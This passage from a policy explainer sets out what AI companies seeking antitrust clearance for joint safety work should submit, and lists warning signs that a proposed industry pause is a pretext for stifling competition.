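- **A public sponsor.** A letter from the agency that wants the work done, naming the official who will attend meetings and stating what that official can order.
- **The benefit to customers.** For example, how many days sooner each company could repair a flaw if it received its competitors' reports.
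- **A list of data.** Every item the companies will exchange, who will see it and when they will delete it. Prices, customers, computing budgets and launch dates should not be on the list.
- **Independent decisions.** A promise that each company will keep deciding for itself what to train, release and charge.
- **Rules for joining.** Published criteria that a small developer can meet without paying for a laboratory of its own.
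- **An end.** A date, and the name of an outsider who can end the work earlier.
- **Rejected alternatives.** An explanation of why public reports, separate testing or a government order would not be enough.
- **Records.** Minutes and messages that officials can inspect, and a review after the work ends.

A request for a pause would need all of this except the promise to make independent decisions on training and release, which a pause would break. The applicants should therefore take that request to Congress or to an agency with the power to order a pause.

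### Signs of a pretext

Critics such as Hanley and Rao suspect the companies' motives. Singh recalls that OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous, but the large-scale harms it had warned of did not follow the model's release. A false alarm does not prove bad faith, because a company may be cautious about a risk it does not yet understand. Officials can learn more from the terms of a proposed agreement than from a past false alarm.

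Officials could start by checking where the threshold is set. If it is just above the participants' current models, they can keep selling those models while newcomers have to stop before catching up. Officials should also ask what each participant would give up, because a company with no launch planned for the next six months loses nothing by promising not to launch in that time.

Discussing topics unrelated to the danger is another warning sign. Engineers repairing a security flaw do not need to know what a competitor charges or which customers it hopes to win. Officials should be equally wary if sales executives attend the meetings, if the companies refuse to let an official attend, or if they reject an independent tester who could confirm the risk.

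The companies' internal documents may show what they expect to gain. An estimate of how many people a pause would protect supports the request, while a forecast of higher subscription prices undermines it. If the companies remain paused after an independent tester confirms that they have repaired the fault that triggered the pause, they should have to explain why.
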